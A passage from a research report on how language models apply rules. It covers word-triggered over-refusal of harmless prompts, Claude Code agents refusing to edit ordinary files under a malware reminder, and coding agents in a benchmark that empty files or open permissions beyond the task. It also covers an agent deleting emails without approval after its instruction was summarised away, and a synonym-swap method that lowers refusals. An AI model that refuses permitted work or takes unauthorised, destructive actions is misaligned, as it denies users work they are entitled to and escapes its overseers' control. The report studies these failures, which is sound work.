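where h stands for the activations just before the model starts its reply. Averaging D over all the prompts and 24 word pairs gives a single direction, μ. For 21 of the 24 pairs the average difference pointed almost the same way, so quite different words shift the activations similarly. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding half of μ to the activations for 256 harmless prompts raised refusals by 5.8 points, which shows that the direction influences refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

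They then used μ as a ruler. A word's score is

score(w) = average over 48 harmless prompts of [shift along μ when w is appended] ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's positions along μ across OR-Bench's hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words this way for Qwen3.5-4B. "Hack" came out higher than 99% of them, "bomb" higher than 97% and "shoot" higher than 91%. Sexual terms and slurs scored highest of all.

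The scores predict behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues appended each of ten very high-scoring words to 20 harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. The added word may have changed the request, though. In 98.6% of those refusals the model treated it as part of what the user wanted, and a person might also hesitate over an otherwise innocent question ending in "pedophilia".

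Replacing a word already in the request avoids this oddity. For each harmless prompt, Zhang and colleagues had another model suggest synonyms with no harmful associations for the highest-scoring content word, then substituted the synonym with the lowest score. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, this lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that scored near zero lowered them by 1 to 5 points. Choosing at random from the suggested synonyms worked nearly as well as choosing the lowest-scoring one, so the scores are more useful for finding the word to replace than for choosing its substitute.

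A synonym can change what a prompt asks for, and here it often did. Two judge models that had no part in the rewriting accepted only 33% and 53% of the new prompts as the same request, compared with more than 80% for the control replacements. On the prompts that both judges accepted, replacing the high-scoring word still lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 20 points, while the control replacement changed it by no more than 4. Vocabulary therefore has a real effect even under the strictest check. No person has checked the synonyms, though doing so would be useful.

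### How far refusals follow the actual harm

Most refusals in that experiment persisted after the word was replaced. Qwen3.5-4B refused 92.9% of the original prompts and about 65% after the replacement. Across the eight models, the replacement eliminated between a quarter and a little under half of all refusals. These figures don't measure the total effect of vocabulary, because some of the new prompts asked for something different and others may have kept a second alarming word. But they are hard to reconcile with a model that refuses because of one word alone. Some of the remaining refusals may come from content that only resembles harmful content, as in the filing cabinet example.

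The score of a word also depends on its surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the scan on 40 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refuses, "bomb" dropped from the 97th percentile to the 70th and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. In another check they used XSTest prompts whose most prominent word was "kill", some harmless and some harmful. The position along μ separated the two groups almost completely. Given one harmless and one harmful prompt at random, it ranked them correctly 94% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. These models do register the difference between killing a process and killing a person, even though they sometimes refuse both. (Separate internal directions for harmfulness and for refusal may be part of the reason.)

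The leading models' low refusal rates on XSTest support the same conclusion. A model that refused whenever a prompt contained an alarming word could not answer 99.6% of a test full of such words and still decline real threats. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models, which declined 95% of those about violent crime. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested mostly different models.

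However, XSTest has been public for years, which weakens it as evidence. A developer who trains a model on many questions like "kill a Python process" will get a low refusal rate whether or not the model has learned why such questions are fine. If it hasn't, it would have learned a second set of cues that cancel the first. That would explain the much higher refusal rates on FalseReject, but they could also be higher because its prompts are closer to real harm.

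Newer models explain their refusals more. Of the refusals Li and colleagues collected, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave none, and most of the rest cited the model's own rules. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical one in 92%. The trend isn't uniform, because Claude Opus 3, also from 2024, already relied heavily on moral judgments. Li and colleagues recorded the kind of reason but not whether it suited the request, and they used only harmful prompts, for which a sensible reason is easy to find.

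A model can give a reason that mentions the request but is still useless. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one of Kim and Kim's models replied that it couldn't give information that might cause harm, then advised caution when handling balloons. Anyone counting reasons would include this reply, because it refers to the request and gives an ethical reason, but the reason seems to have been added to justify a refusal that "blow up" had already set off. Training the same small model on explanations that named the requested act made it noticeably better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which is stronger evidence that reasons matter.

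### When the limit is a topic

Single words can also set off wrong refusals when an operator limits the topics a model may discuss. Safety training may have made the model wary of "kill", but no developer has trained it to be wary of "football" for a recipe app. If it wrongly declines a question because of that word, the more likely cause is that the word is unrelated to the vocabulary of the system prompt.

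A system prompt might tell a model to discuss only cooking. The question "What should I cook for twelve people watching the football?" mentions sport but is about cooking, while "What's a good recipe for a winning fantasy football team?" contains the word "recipe" but is not. A model that matched wording might refuse the first question or answer the second, whereas one that inferred what the operator wanted would do neither.

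A fair test has to count both errors, each as a share of the cases in which it could occur:

wrongful refusal rate = in-topic requests refused ÷ all in-topic requests

wrongful answer rate = off-topic requests answered ÷ all off-topic requests

A model that declines everything scores 0% on wrongful answers and 100% on wrongful refusals, so neither figure means much without the other. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) applies this kind of scoring to the related decision of whether an AI agent should go ahead with an action or hold back. Always going ahead would be right in 52.8% of its cases, so a single accuracy figure could hide how often a model makes each kind of error. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back.

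Those rates concern actions, and topic limits may not produce the same imbalance. An agent that wrongly goes ahead may do damage, so developers have good reason to train against that. A recipe app that answers a stray question about football does its operator little harm, and training models to be helpful makes them more inclined to answer. With topic limits, models might therefore wrongly answer more often than they wrongly refuse. As with the cheaper kettle, people would also need to settle doubtful cases before a test, such as whether a question about which beer goes with chilli counts as cooking.

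## Rules applied more widely than intended

Models often have to infer a rule's scope from context. Suppose a system prompt has a paragraph about refunds that ends "Keep answers to two sentences", and a customer asks how to assemble a wardrobe. If the model explains the assembly in two sentences, it has applied the rule too widely. The operator may never notice, because the customer still got an answer.

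Several processes could produce that short reply. The model may be matching templates, shortening the reply because the question resembles others it learned to answer briefly. It may instead be reading the rule literally and applying it to everything its words cover, and "answers" covers all answers. Rewording that keeps the meaning might change a template matcher's behavior but not a literal reader's. Neither process involves working out what the rule is for. The model may also have tried to infer the operator's purpose and wrongly assumed that the operator wants brevity everywhere.

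### Measuring how far a rule spreads

An early test comes from Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*. They gave a model one-sentence corrections, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and checked where its behaviour changed. They wrote 50 corrections themselves and had GPT-4 write another 50, all meant to apply only in some contexts. One correction tells the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. The prompts for it include these:

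| Kind of prompt | Relation to the correction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | The correction applies | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." |
| Near-scope | Similar words or subject, but the correction doesn't apply | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" |
| Out-of-scope | Unrelated | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" |

The near-scope prompts are the most useful because they show whether a model can tell the prompts a rule covers from those that only resemble them. A model that reacted to the word "Python" might answer the question about Python's popularity with a snippet of code.

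Two scores summarise the results. One, g(x, y, ȳ), compares the response to a prompt x after the correction, y, with the unmodified model's response, ȳ. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when y follows the correction better. GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, and simple programs handled 14 corrections that could be checked automatically, such as those about length.

S_in = average of g(x, y, ȳ) over in-scope prompts

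S_out = average of |g(x, y, ȳ)| over near-scope and out-of-scope prompts

A good method has a high S_in and a low S_out. Because S_out uses absolute values, a change in either direction counts as damage. Random differences also can't cancel out, so S_out would probably be somewhat above zero even if the correction had no effect.

| Method | S_in | S_out |
|---|---|---|
| Correction placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
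| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on corrected responses | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus examples where behaviour should not change | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Training to prefer corrected responses over the originals | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Placing the correction in the prompt, as an operator would, gave the best adherence but nearly the worst spread, even though the prompt told the model to apply the correction only where it was relevant. Having the model reason before answering cut the spread by about half, but it also cut adherence by about 40%, so reasoning seems mostly to have made the model more reluctant to apply the correction anywhere.

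C3PO is the researchers' own method. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the correction might matter, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The model answers all of them without the correction, then revises its in-scope answers to follow it. Training minimises

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

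L_DPO is low when the model favours the revised answer over its original one. Each L_SFT is low when the model still gives its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two terms. Without them, the method is the one in the fifth row of the table, which had the widest spread. The refusal training in the previous section failed in much the same way when the training data included few harmless requests with answers.

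The success of C3PO is weak evidence about whether a model can infer scope, because GPT-4 had already set the boundary by writing the near-scope prompts. The model being trained was Mistral 7B, which is small and long out of date. S_out also combines two kinds of error. Answering the question about Python's popularity with a code snippet would suggest template matching. A curt reply about the Haitian revolution would look more like a model applying whatever its prompt contains to whatever comes next, rather than template matching, since that question shares nothing with the correction.

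### When a rule covers a task

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, give a formal condition for when a rule applies:

Applicable(r, T) ≡ σ(r) covers scope(T)

Here r is a rule, T is the task, σ(r) is the rule's documented scope, and scope(T) is the scope of the answer the task requires. The main example concerns software licences. Most Android software uses the Apache 2.0 licence, but Android's documentation makes an exception for patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the system, and places them under GPLv2. GPLv2 is therefore the correct answer to "Which licence do the kernel patches use?" It is the wrong answer to "Which licence covers most Android software?", even though every fact used to reach it is true, because the exception doesn't cover that question.

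Fan and colleagues studied systems that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents. They added accurate documents that openly stated the limits of their rules, then asked questions outside those limits. The documents contained no commands, so this differs from getting a model to obey stray instructions in reference text. Across four sets of questions and three models, the models gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance an average of 47.1% of the time. An automated search had designed the documents to cause these errors, so this is not the error rate in ordinary use.

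For 76.2% of the answers that matched the chosen error, the model correctly judged the rule inapplicable when the researchers asked it directly. So the models could mostly recognise when the rule didn't apply, but they didn't act on this when answering. In a smaller comparison, stating the rule's scope more clearly, with the same facts in the same order, reduced the errors from 70.8% to 22.6%.

Template matching is a more plausible explanation for these errors than literal reading or a wrong guess at purpose. A retrieval system picks documents for their similarity to the question, so the misapplied rule was always on a similar topic. A learned heuristic would also fit. In most training examples, the documents placed before a question presumably help to answer it, so a model could learn to use them without checking whether each rule applies. Literal reading can't easily explain the errors,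 because a model that read the rules literally would follow a limit stated in plain words. A wrong guess at purpose doesn't fit well either, since there was little to guess.

The condition is harder to use with system prompts because σ(r) is the *documented* scope, and operators document scope badly. For example, "Keep answers to two sentences" states no scope. A model can take the wording literally and conclude that the rule covers every answer, or it can estimate what the operator meant.

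### The malware reminder in Claude Code

In April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it refused to edit ordinary code. Each time the agent read a file, Claude Code attached a reminder about malware to the tool's output, apparently to stop people from using the agent to improve malicious software.

Sources quote the reminder differently. The version in rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post that promotes its author's template for agent rules, begins with a warning that the file may contain malware. It instructs the model to analyse the code and alert the user if the file is malware. A separate sentence follows: "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." Other versions instruct the model to consider whether the code is malware, and contain the same ban.

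A human reader carries the condition over from the previous sentence and takes the ban to mean "if this is malware, refuse to improve it", but as written, the ban has no condition. Both readings require the agent to refuse to improve real malware, but only the unconditional one forbids it from editing ordinary code. In Fan and colleagues' terms, the author meant σ(r) to be malicious files, but the sentence on its own gives a σ(r) that includes every file the agent opens. Under that reading, an agent that reads files to change them will refuse most of its work.

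The ban is ambiguous in the version that rentierdigital quotes. There, "the code" already refers to whatever file the model is analysing, so the ban can grammatically be read as unconditional. But the sentence just before it says what to do if the file is malware, so "the code" could also mean the malicious code. A model that refused to edit harmless files would then have followed the less sensible of two grammatical readings.

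*Regression*, a discussion thread on the programming site Hacker News, includes the most informative report. A developer was using Claude Managed Agents, a related Anthropic product, to write code. The agents checked each file for malware and judged each one harmless. They then interpreted the reminder as still forbidding them to write or improve any code, and quit.

The developer's account best fits a literal reading of the instruction. If these agents had been template matching, reacting to code that resembled malware, they would have refused suspicious-looking files and edited the rest, but they refused even after deciding that a file was not malware. A wrong guess at the instruction's purpose is also not very plausible, because hardly anyone could suppose that a company selling a coding agent wanted it never to edit code. Anthropic had also said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, would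 follow instructions more literally, and the complaints multiplied after its release on 16 April.

However, the case is weaker than it looks because it rests on user reports. People whose agents worked normally had no reason to post, so the reports can't show how often agents refuse. In one report on GitHub, a site where programmers file bug reports, a user gave the same prompt to five subagents (helper agents that each take part of a job), and three refused while two finished. According to rentierdigital, the subagents differed only in which files they had to read first, but with five runs the split could also be chance. One that refused explained that reminders from the surrounding software took precedence over user instructions. That could mean the model saw a conflict between the two and chose to obey the reminder, which is a different fault from dropping a condition. The model's explanation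 may also be wrong.

Opus 4.7 may not be the whole cause. rentierdigital reports that an earlier version of Claude Code had supposedly fixed the same bug two months before Opus 4.7 came out. If so, models that Anthropic hadn't advertised as more literal were refusing too. The cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 could also have blocked some of the work. Anthropic has not confirmed the reminder's wording as the cause, as rentierdigital concedes.

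Bolt, a service that builds software with AI models, described a similar problem on its status page. Opus 4.7 was adding comments about whether normal code was "malicious" or "benign", and sometimes paused or failed to finish. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and advised customers to switch to Opus 4.6 or to Sonnet, another Claude model. The advice suggests that the problem depended on the model, but Bolt didn't attribute it to a literal reading of instructions.

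One user on Hacker News told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning the files. An unconditional ban would still have applied, so if Claude then edited the code, it was treating the ban as conditional. A fairly simple experiment could show whether the ban's wording causes the refusals. Researchers would run the same model many times on the same ordinary files, using the reminder as written in one set of runs and adding "If the file is malware" before the ban in the other. If the refusals disappeared in the second set, the missing condition would be the cause.

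### A word limit that made code worse

Anthropic measured the effect of another instruction from the same week. On the day it released Opus 4.7, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the agent less wordy. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail", according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

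Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after adding it. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so its effect may not be 3% in every setting.

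There are two possible explanations for the worse code. The model may have extended a rule about messages to the work itself, planning or checking less because it wrongly guessed that the operator wanted less of everything. Or it may have done exactly what the line required and written worse code as a result. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the text between tool calls may have been useful working-out. In that case, the model applied the rule where its author intended, but the author misjudged its effect on the code.

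The placement of the exception may also have mattered. "Unless the task requires more detail" applies only to the limit on final responses, so the 25-word limit has no exception. A reader who inferred the purpose would probably still allow a longer note before a difficult edit, while a literal reader would not. Anthropic didn't report separate results for the two limits. But Opus 4.6 declined similarly, which suggests that the newer model's more literal reading isn't needed to explain the drop.

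Some of the agents in the malware reports were probably working under both the malware reminder and the word limits, which complicates the reports a little. Users described the refusals in version 2.1.111 of Claude Code, and the word limits weren't removed until version 2.1.116. A length limit could make an agent's work worse, but it wouldn't readily produce a polite refusal about malware. Anthropic attributes that spring's complaints about quality to the word limits, a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that discarded earlier reasoning. It doesn't mention the malware reminder in its account.

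### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent can also interpret a permission too broadly. A user who asks an agent to change one file has authorised only that change and whatever it strictly needs, but the agent may treat the request as covering more. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents complete a harmless task and do unrequested damage along the way.

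In the paper's main example, a user wants a script that appends a second file to the first and renumbers the lines. The script must be safe to run repeatedly, without adding the same content twice. The agent's script merges the files correctly, then empties the second file. Running it again adds nothing, as the user asked, but the second file's original contents are gone from it.

To build the test, the researchers started with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks, each with a program that checks the result. A language model changed each request slightly, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second program to detect a particular kind of damage. An agent then attempted the task. If it passed the first check and also caused the damage, the task became a candidate. Otherwise the language model revised its change, with up to five attempts in all. This produced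 1,046 candidates, and two judge models picked the best 150.

Four stronger agents, none of which had helped to build the test, then attempted each task once.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the damage | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
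| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks and caused the damage while doing so in 58.2%. Every task in the set had already led a weaker agent to cause the damage, so these figures don't estimate how often agents do harm in normal use, but they show that stronger agents often repeat the weaker ones' mistakes. The models in *SteerBench-Work* rarely acted when they should have held back, but they faced an explicit decision about whether to act. An agent writing a script may cause the damage without considering it as a separate decision.

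Some of the tasks are open to dispute. A few users, for example, might be happy for a script to empty a file after merging its contents. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 tasks, and a majority accepted 84% of them as realistic requests with unintended damage and a correct check. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate. Even if 16% of the whole set were invalid and the agents had "failed" all of those tasks, harmful completions of valid tasks would still make up about 42% of the total.

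Template matching alone explains little of this, because the agents had to write working scripts for particular files. Literal reading explains the case of the merged files fairly well, since the script met every stated requirement and the user didn't ask the agent to preserve the second file. But the user hadn't authorised the agent to empty that file either, so a strictly literal agent would have had no reason to think this was allowed.

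Another case in the test looks more like a wrong guess at purpose. A user wanted "no access issues for teammates", and the agent gave every account on the machine permission to read, change and run the files. This served the user's stated aim but went well beyond what it required. A learned heuristic could also explain both cases. The agents could run some of the tests themselves, and their system prompt told them to keep working until they had solved the task. An agent that had learned to pass tests in the quickest way would empty the file and loosen the permissions without estimating whether the user would object. Fan and colleagues' direct question would help here too, because an agent that says the user would object to losing the second file, and then empties it anyway, hasn't misjudged what the user wants.

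## Rules applied more narrowly than intended

A furniture shop uses a model to write descriptions of twelve chairs for its website. An employee reads the first description and replies, "Give the dimensions in centimetres." The model corrects that description, then gives the second chair's dimensions in inches. It has applied her instruction too narrowly, since almost anyone would assume she meant all twelve chairs.

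At least three things could cause this. Software may have cut or summarised the earlier part of a long conversation, removing the instruction from the text the model receives. The model may still have the instruction but interpret it literally, as a correction only to the description she had just seen, because training has led it to do no more than the words require. Or it may treat the instruction as applying everywhere but fail to recognise a case where it applies, perhaps because the second chair's measurements are in a paragraph copied from the supplier.

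The employee gets inches in each case, but only a failure to see that the rule applies is direct evidence that the model is weak at inferring intent. A model that no longer has the instruction can't work out its purpose, and a model trained to read instructions literally may have inferred the purpose without acting on it.

### What developers say about their own models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it told customers that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas the new one "takes the instructions literally". It advised them to adjust their old prompts. In its migration guide for developers, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another" and does not infer requests that the user didn't make.

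The same description appears in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* and *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*. In both, Anthropic says the literal reading is most noticeable at lower effort levels. Effort is a setting that controls how much text a model produces for a task. Developers who want an instruction to apply broadly should state its scope, for example "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

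Anthropic's documentation is less consistent about Opus 5. The migration guide lists literal reading among the changes that carry forward from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no section on it and warns of nearly the opposite problem, that Opus 5 can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgment about what the task should be. It does warn that if a code-review prompt asks only for high-severity issues, the model may take this literally and report less. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't list literal reading among the differences from Opus 5, which suggests only that Anthropic saw no change worth flagging.

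OpenAI similarly describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", and lists this under improved instruction following. So both companies present literal reading as at least partly an improvement.

None of these statements reports an experiment, and the companies give no figures for how often a model fails to apply an instruction to the next item. Guides of this kind also tend to focus on whatever causes problems with customers' prompts. Still, they make clear that the same prompt can have different effects on different models. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises users to reread their standing instructions, because the model may now follow "be brief" or "skip the obvious parts" more precisely. An operator who wrote "be brief" for a model that only partly followed it may find the next model's answers too short.

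### Instructions lost when a conversation is summarised

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation approaches that limit, many systems compact it, usually by having a language model write a summary that replaces it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to instructions that should still apply afterwards.

They call such an instruction a side constraint. It is a requirement or preference from the user that governs how the system carries out a task, and it stays in force for later relevant responses and actions until the user changes it, the user withdraws it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the main task intact. In their example, a user asks a model to email Sarah that he'll be late, and to show him the draft before sending anything "from now on". Telling Sarah is the task. Showing drafts is the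 side constraint, and it covers later emails too. (In their set-up the system summarises only the user's and the model's messages, so an operator's system prompt would normally escape this kind of loss.)

Their first experiment was based on a reported incident in which an AI agent deleted emails after its user had told it to confirm before acting. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the system summarised it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion.

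In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The sessions combine 20 random starts with five continuation messages, so they are probably not 100 independent tests, but the difference is large.

Losing the instruction doesn't explain every deletion. When the researchers restated it in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. It may have taken "continue" as the approval it had been told to wait for, especially if the summary described the task as deleting emails, as at least one did. If so, the agent misjudged whether the rule still applied. Literal reading is an unlikely explanation, because the literal instruction was to wait.

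In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 150 long sessions (50 of chat, 50 of tool use and 50 of online research). In the standard version, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, and opened with "For the rest of this session". A judge model then checked whether the summary still contained it.

On average, across very different methods, the constraint survived 17% of the time. One method keeps only the five most recent turns, so it could hardly preserve an instruction from the start of a long chat. GPT-5.4-mini, the best summariser, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the conditions.

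The researchers also tested behaviour by giving gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. As a remedy, they tried having a small model copy any side constraint from each user message to a separate list, which the system added to the summary.

| Kind of session | Constraints kept in the summary | Compliant answers, summary alone | Compliant answers, list added | Compliant answers, constraint restated just before the question |
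|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

(The figures are averages over several methods. Those in the second column are below 17%, presumably because they leave out GPT-5.4-mini.)

With two possible answers, a model that has never seen the constraint will often pick the compliant one anyway. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

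effective retention = (c_comp − c_full) ÷ (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the share of compliant answers after the summary, c_full is the share when the model has the full conversation but nobody stated the constraint, and c_ub is the share when the constraint comes right after the summary. A value of 0 means the summary preserved none of the constraint's effect, and 1 means it preserved all. With the list added, the three kinds of session scored between 0.957 and 1.005.

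So nearly all the under-extension in this test came from the model losing the constraints. The same model applied them to a later question once it had them in front of it. That question asked it to choose between two written answers, which is easier than remembering a rule while working through an inbox, but the researchers saw the same pattern when the model wrote freely and used tools.

In the chat sessions, the model could no longer see almost 99% of the constraints, and it chose the compliant answer 53.9% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The researchers had inserted the constraints into unrelated conversations, so nothing else in the text hinted at them, and the result is not evidence against the model's ability to infer intent. A fair test of unstated requirements would use ones that a sensible reader could work out from the task, such as using centimetres for the second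 chair.

The chat sessions were artificial, joining about 128 separate conversations on average, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer in force, despite the words "for the rest of this session". But the research sessions, each of which was one continuous task, lost nearly as many constraints. The researchers also took 126 constraints that already existed in real software bug reports and feature requests, and looked at the long sessions in which coding agents had worked on those reports and requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

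### When the summariser misjudges the scope

The summariser is usually a language model too, and it must judge which instructions still apply to decide which to keep. Some of the loss could therefore occur because the summariser reads a standing rule too narrowly, as part of a finished exchange, and omits it from the summary given to the next model.

Wang and colleagues varied the wording of the constraints. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b summarised under two sets of instructions. Adding "For the rest of this session" to the constraint raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 18.5% under one set and from 24.4% to 36.3% under the other. The constraint was equally available to the summariser either way, so the added words made the difference. The label "This is an important constraint", which doesn't mention scope, raised survival slightly more, to 22.0% and 38.3%, so the summariser may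 just keep whatever the user emphasises.

Session length also matters. In tool-use sessions of only 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept about 90% of the constraints, and the share fell as the sessions grew. A summariser that misjudged how long such instructions last should have made the same mistake in short sessions, so most of the loss seems more likely to come from missing one sentence among 100,000 tokens. Telling the summariser to look for side constraints helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat sessions, while the small model that read one message at a time kept 90.3%.

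Repeating a constraint during the session also made the model more likely to follow it. Anthropic tells users of Opus 4.7 that they don't need to repeat their directions. That may be sound advice for a model that still has them, but users in very long sessions might do better to repeat them.

### Literal reading as a trained policy

The summarisation results concern rules that the model no longer had. A model that reads literally still has the rule but doesn't apply it beyond its wording. The developers' accounts suggest that such a model can still work out what the rule is for.

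Anthropic says its latest models "are trained for precise instruction following". As a result, a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if he wanted the model to make them. Anthropic supplies two paragraphs that operators can add to their system prompts to adjust this. One tells the model to infer the most useful likely action and proceed when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to hold back unless the user clearly asks for changes.

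If a paragraph in the system prompt can move a model from literal reading to sensible guesses about intent, the model could already make those guesses, since a few sentences don't teach a model a new skill. The example is imperfect evidence of this, though, because the paragraph that invites inference also tells the model to make changes by default. A model could comply by editing the code every time, without inferring anything.

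According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), which came out on the day of the model's release, Opus 4.7 also handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6. If both of the company's claims are right, the model became more literal and better with ambiguous requests at the same time. That would be odd if literal reading came from an inability to work out what people mean. (It is also a post promoting a new product, and gives no figures for the claim.)

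Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8, when told to "be conservative" in a code review, may search the code as thoroughly as before and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges too minor. Someone who counted only the reported bugs would think the model had become worse at finding them, although Anthropic's internal tests showed that it had become better. Counting the cases where a model doesn't extend a rule could mislead in the same way, because the count misses anything the model worked out but didn't act on.

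Developers also have a reason to want literal reading. Anthropic says it suits carefully tuned prompts and automated pipelines, where operators need predictable behaviour. A company that uses a model to copy figures from thousands of invoices doesn't want it guessing what else might be helpful. The guides don't show that Anthropic set out to make its models literal, and literal reading could be a side effect of rewarding exact compliance. Either way, the model would have learned it in training, and a model can learn to read literally even if it is able to infer an instruction's purpose.

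The link with effort levels has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic says that at low effort its models limit their work to what the user asked, which sounds like a policy. A model that reasons less may also miss cases it would otherwise have recognised.

Stopping after the first chair therefore doesn't show that a model failed to infer the employee's intent, but it doesn't show that the model inferred it either, because a model with no idea why the employee wanted centimetres would also stop there. To tell these cases apart, researchers could add a general instruction to the system prompt that mentions neither chairs nor units, such as "Apply each instruction wherever its author would want it". A model that understood the purpose but had been reading literally by policy should then give the other eleven chairs' dimensions in centimetres, but keep the monitor size in inches in a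 remark that one chair suits a desk with a 27-inch monitor. A model that couldn't tell what the employee wanted would probably carry on in inches, or convert the monitor size as well.

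## Judging when a rule's text and purpose disagree

A model may infer a rule's purpose without acting on it, a problem researchers can partly avoid by asking for a verdict instead of an action. They describe a rule, its purpose and something a person did, then ask whether the person broke the rule. When the conduct violates only the wording or only the purpose, the answer shows which the model gives more weight. Psychologists had already asked people such questions, so researchers can compare the models' answers with human ones.

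### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart held that the wording settles most cases. People may argue about whether roller skates count, but the rule plainly forbids an ordinary car. Fuller replied with the example of a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't forbid it, and that nobody could see this without considering the rule's purpose.

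This is partly a disagreement about how people apply rules, which Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including a ban on shoes in a house, meant to keep the house clean. A visitor who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks only the rule's text, while a barefoot visitor with muddy feet breaks only its purpose. Both text and purpose affected the volunteers' judgments, but text had the larger effect. They judged text-only cases to be violations 62% of the time and purpose-only cases 22% of the time.

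In a later experiment, text had more influence than purpose only when the researchers also asked whether the person was morally to blame. Without that question, people rated text-only and purpose-only cases almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale.

Time makes a difference as well. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, made some people answer within four seconds and others wait at least 15 seconds and explain their answers. These are the shares who said the person had broken the rule:

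| What the conduct breaks | Answer within 4 seconds | Answer after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor purpose | 7% | 6% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Text only | 52% | 67% |
| Both | 94% | 96% |

People also gave weight to a purpose mainly when they approved of it. One rule forbade a family to touch anyone outside the home. Some participants read that the family wanted to avoid a dangerous virus, others that it wanted to protect its racial purity. Across four such rules, violating a decent purpose raised the violation rating by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, while violating an immoral one raised it by 0.35, an increase that could be due to chance. So apparent respect for a rule's purpose is partly moral judgment. An operator's purposes are mostly commercial, and it's unclear how much weight people would give to a shop's wish to keep its customers.

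### Four rules, old and new

Earlier work had found that models' verdicts on these published vignettes (short invented cases) closely resemble people's. But the models' training data could have included the vignettes, and perhaps the results. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, therefore wrote a matching set of new vignettes as the starting point for five experiments on 13 models. They finished collecting data for the first experiment in January 2025, and the four models in it had training data ending no later than May 2024.

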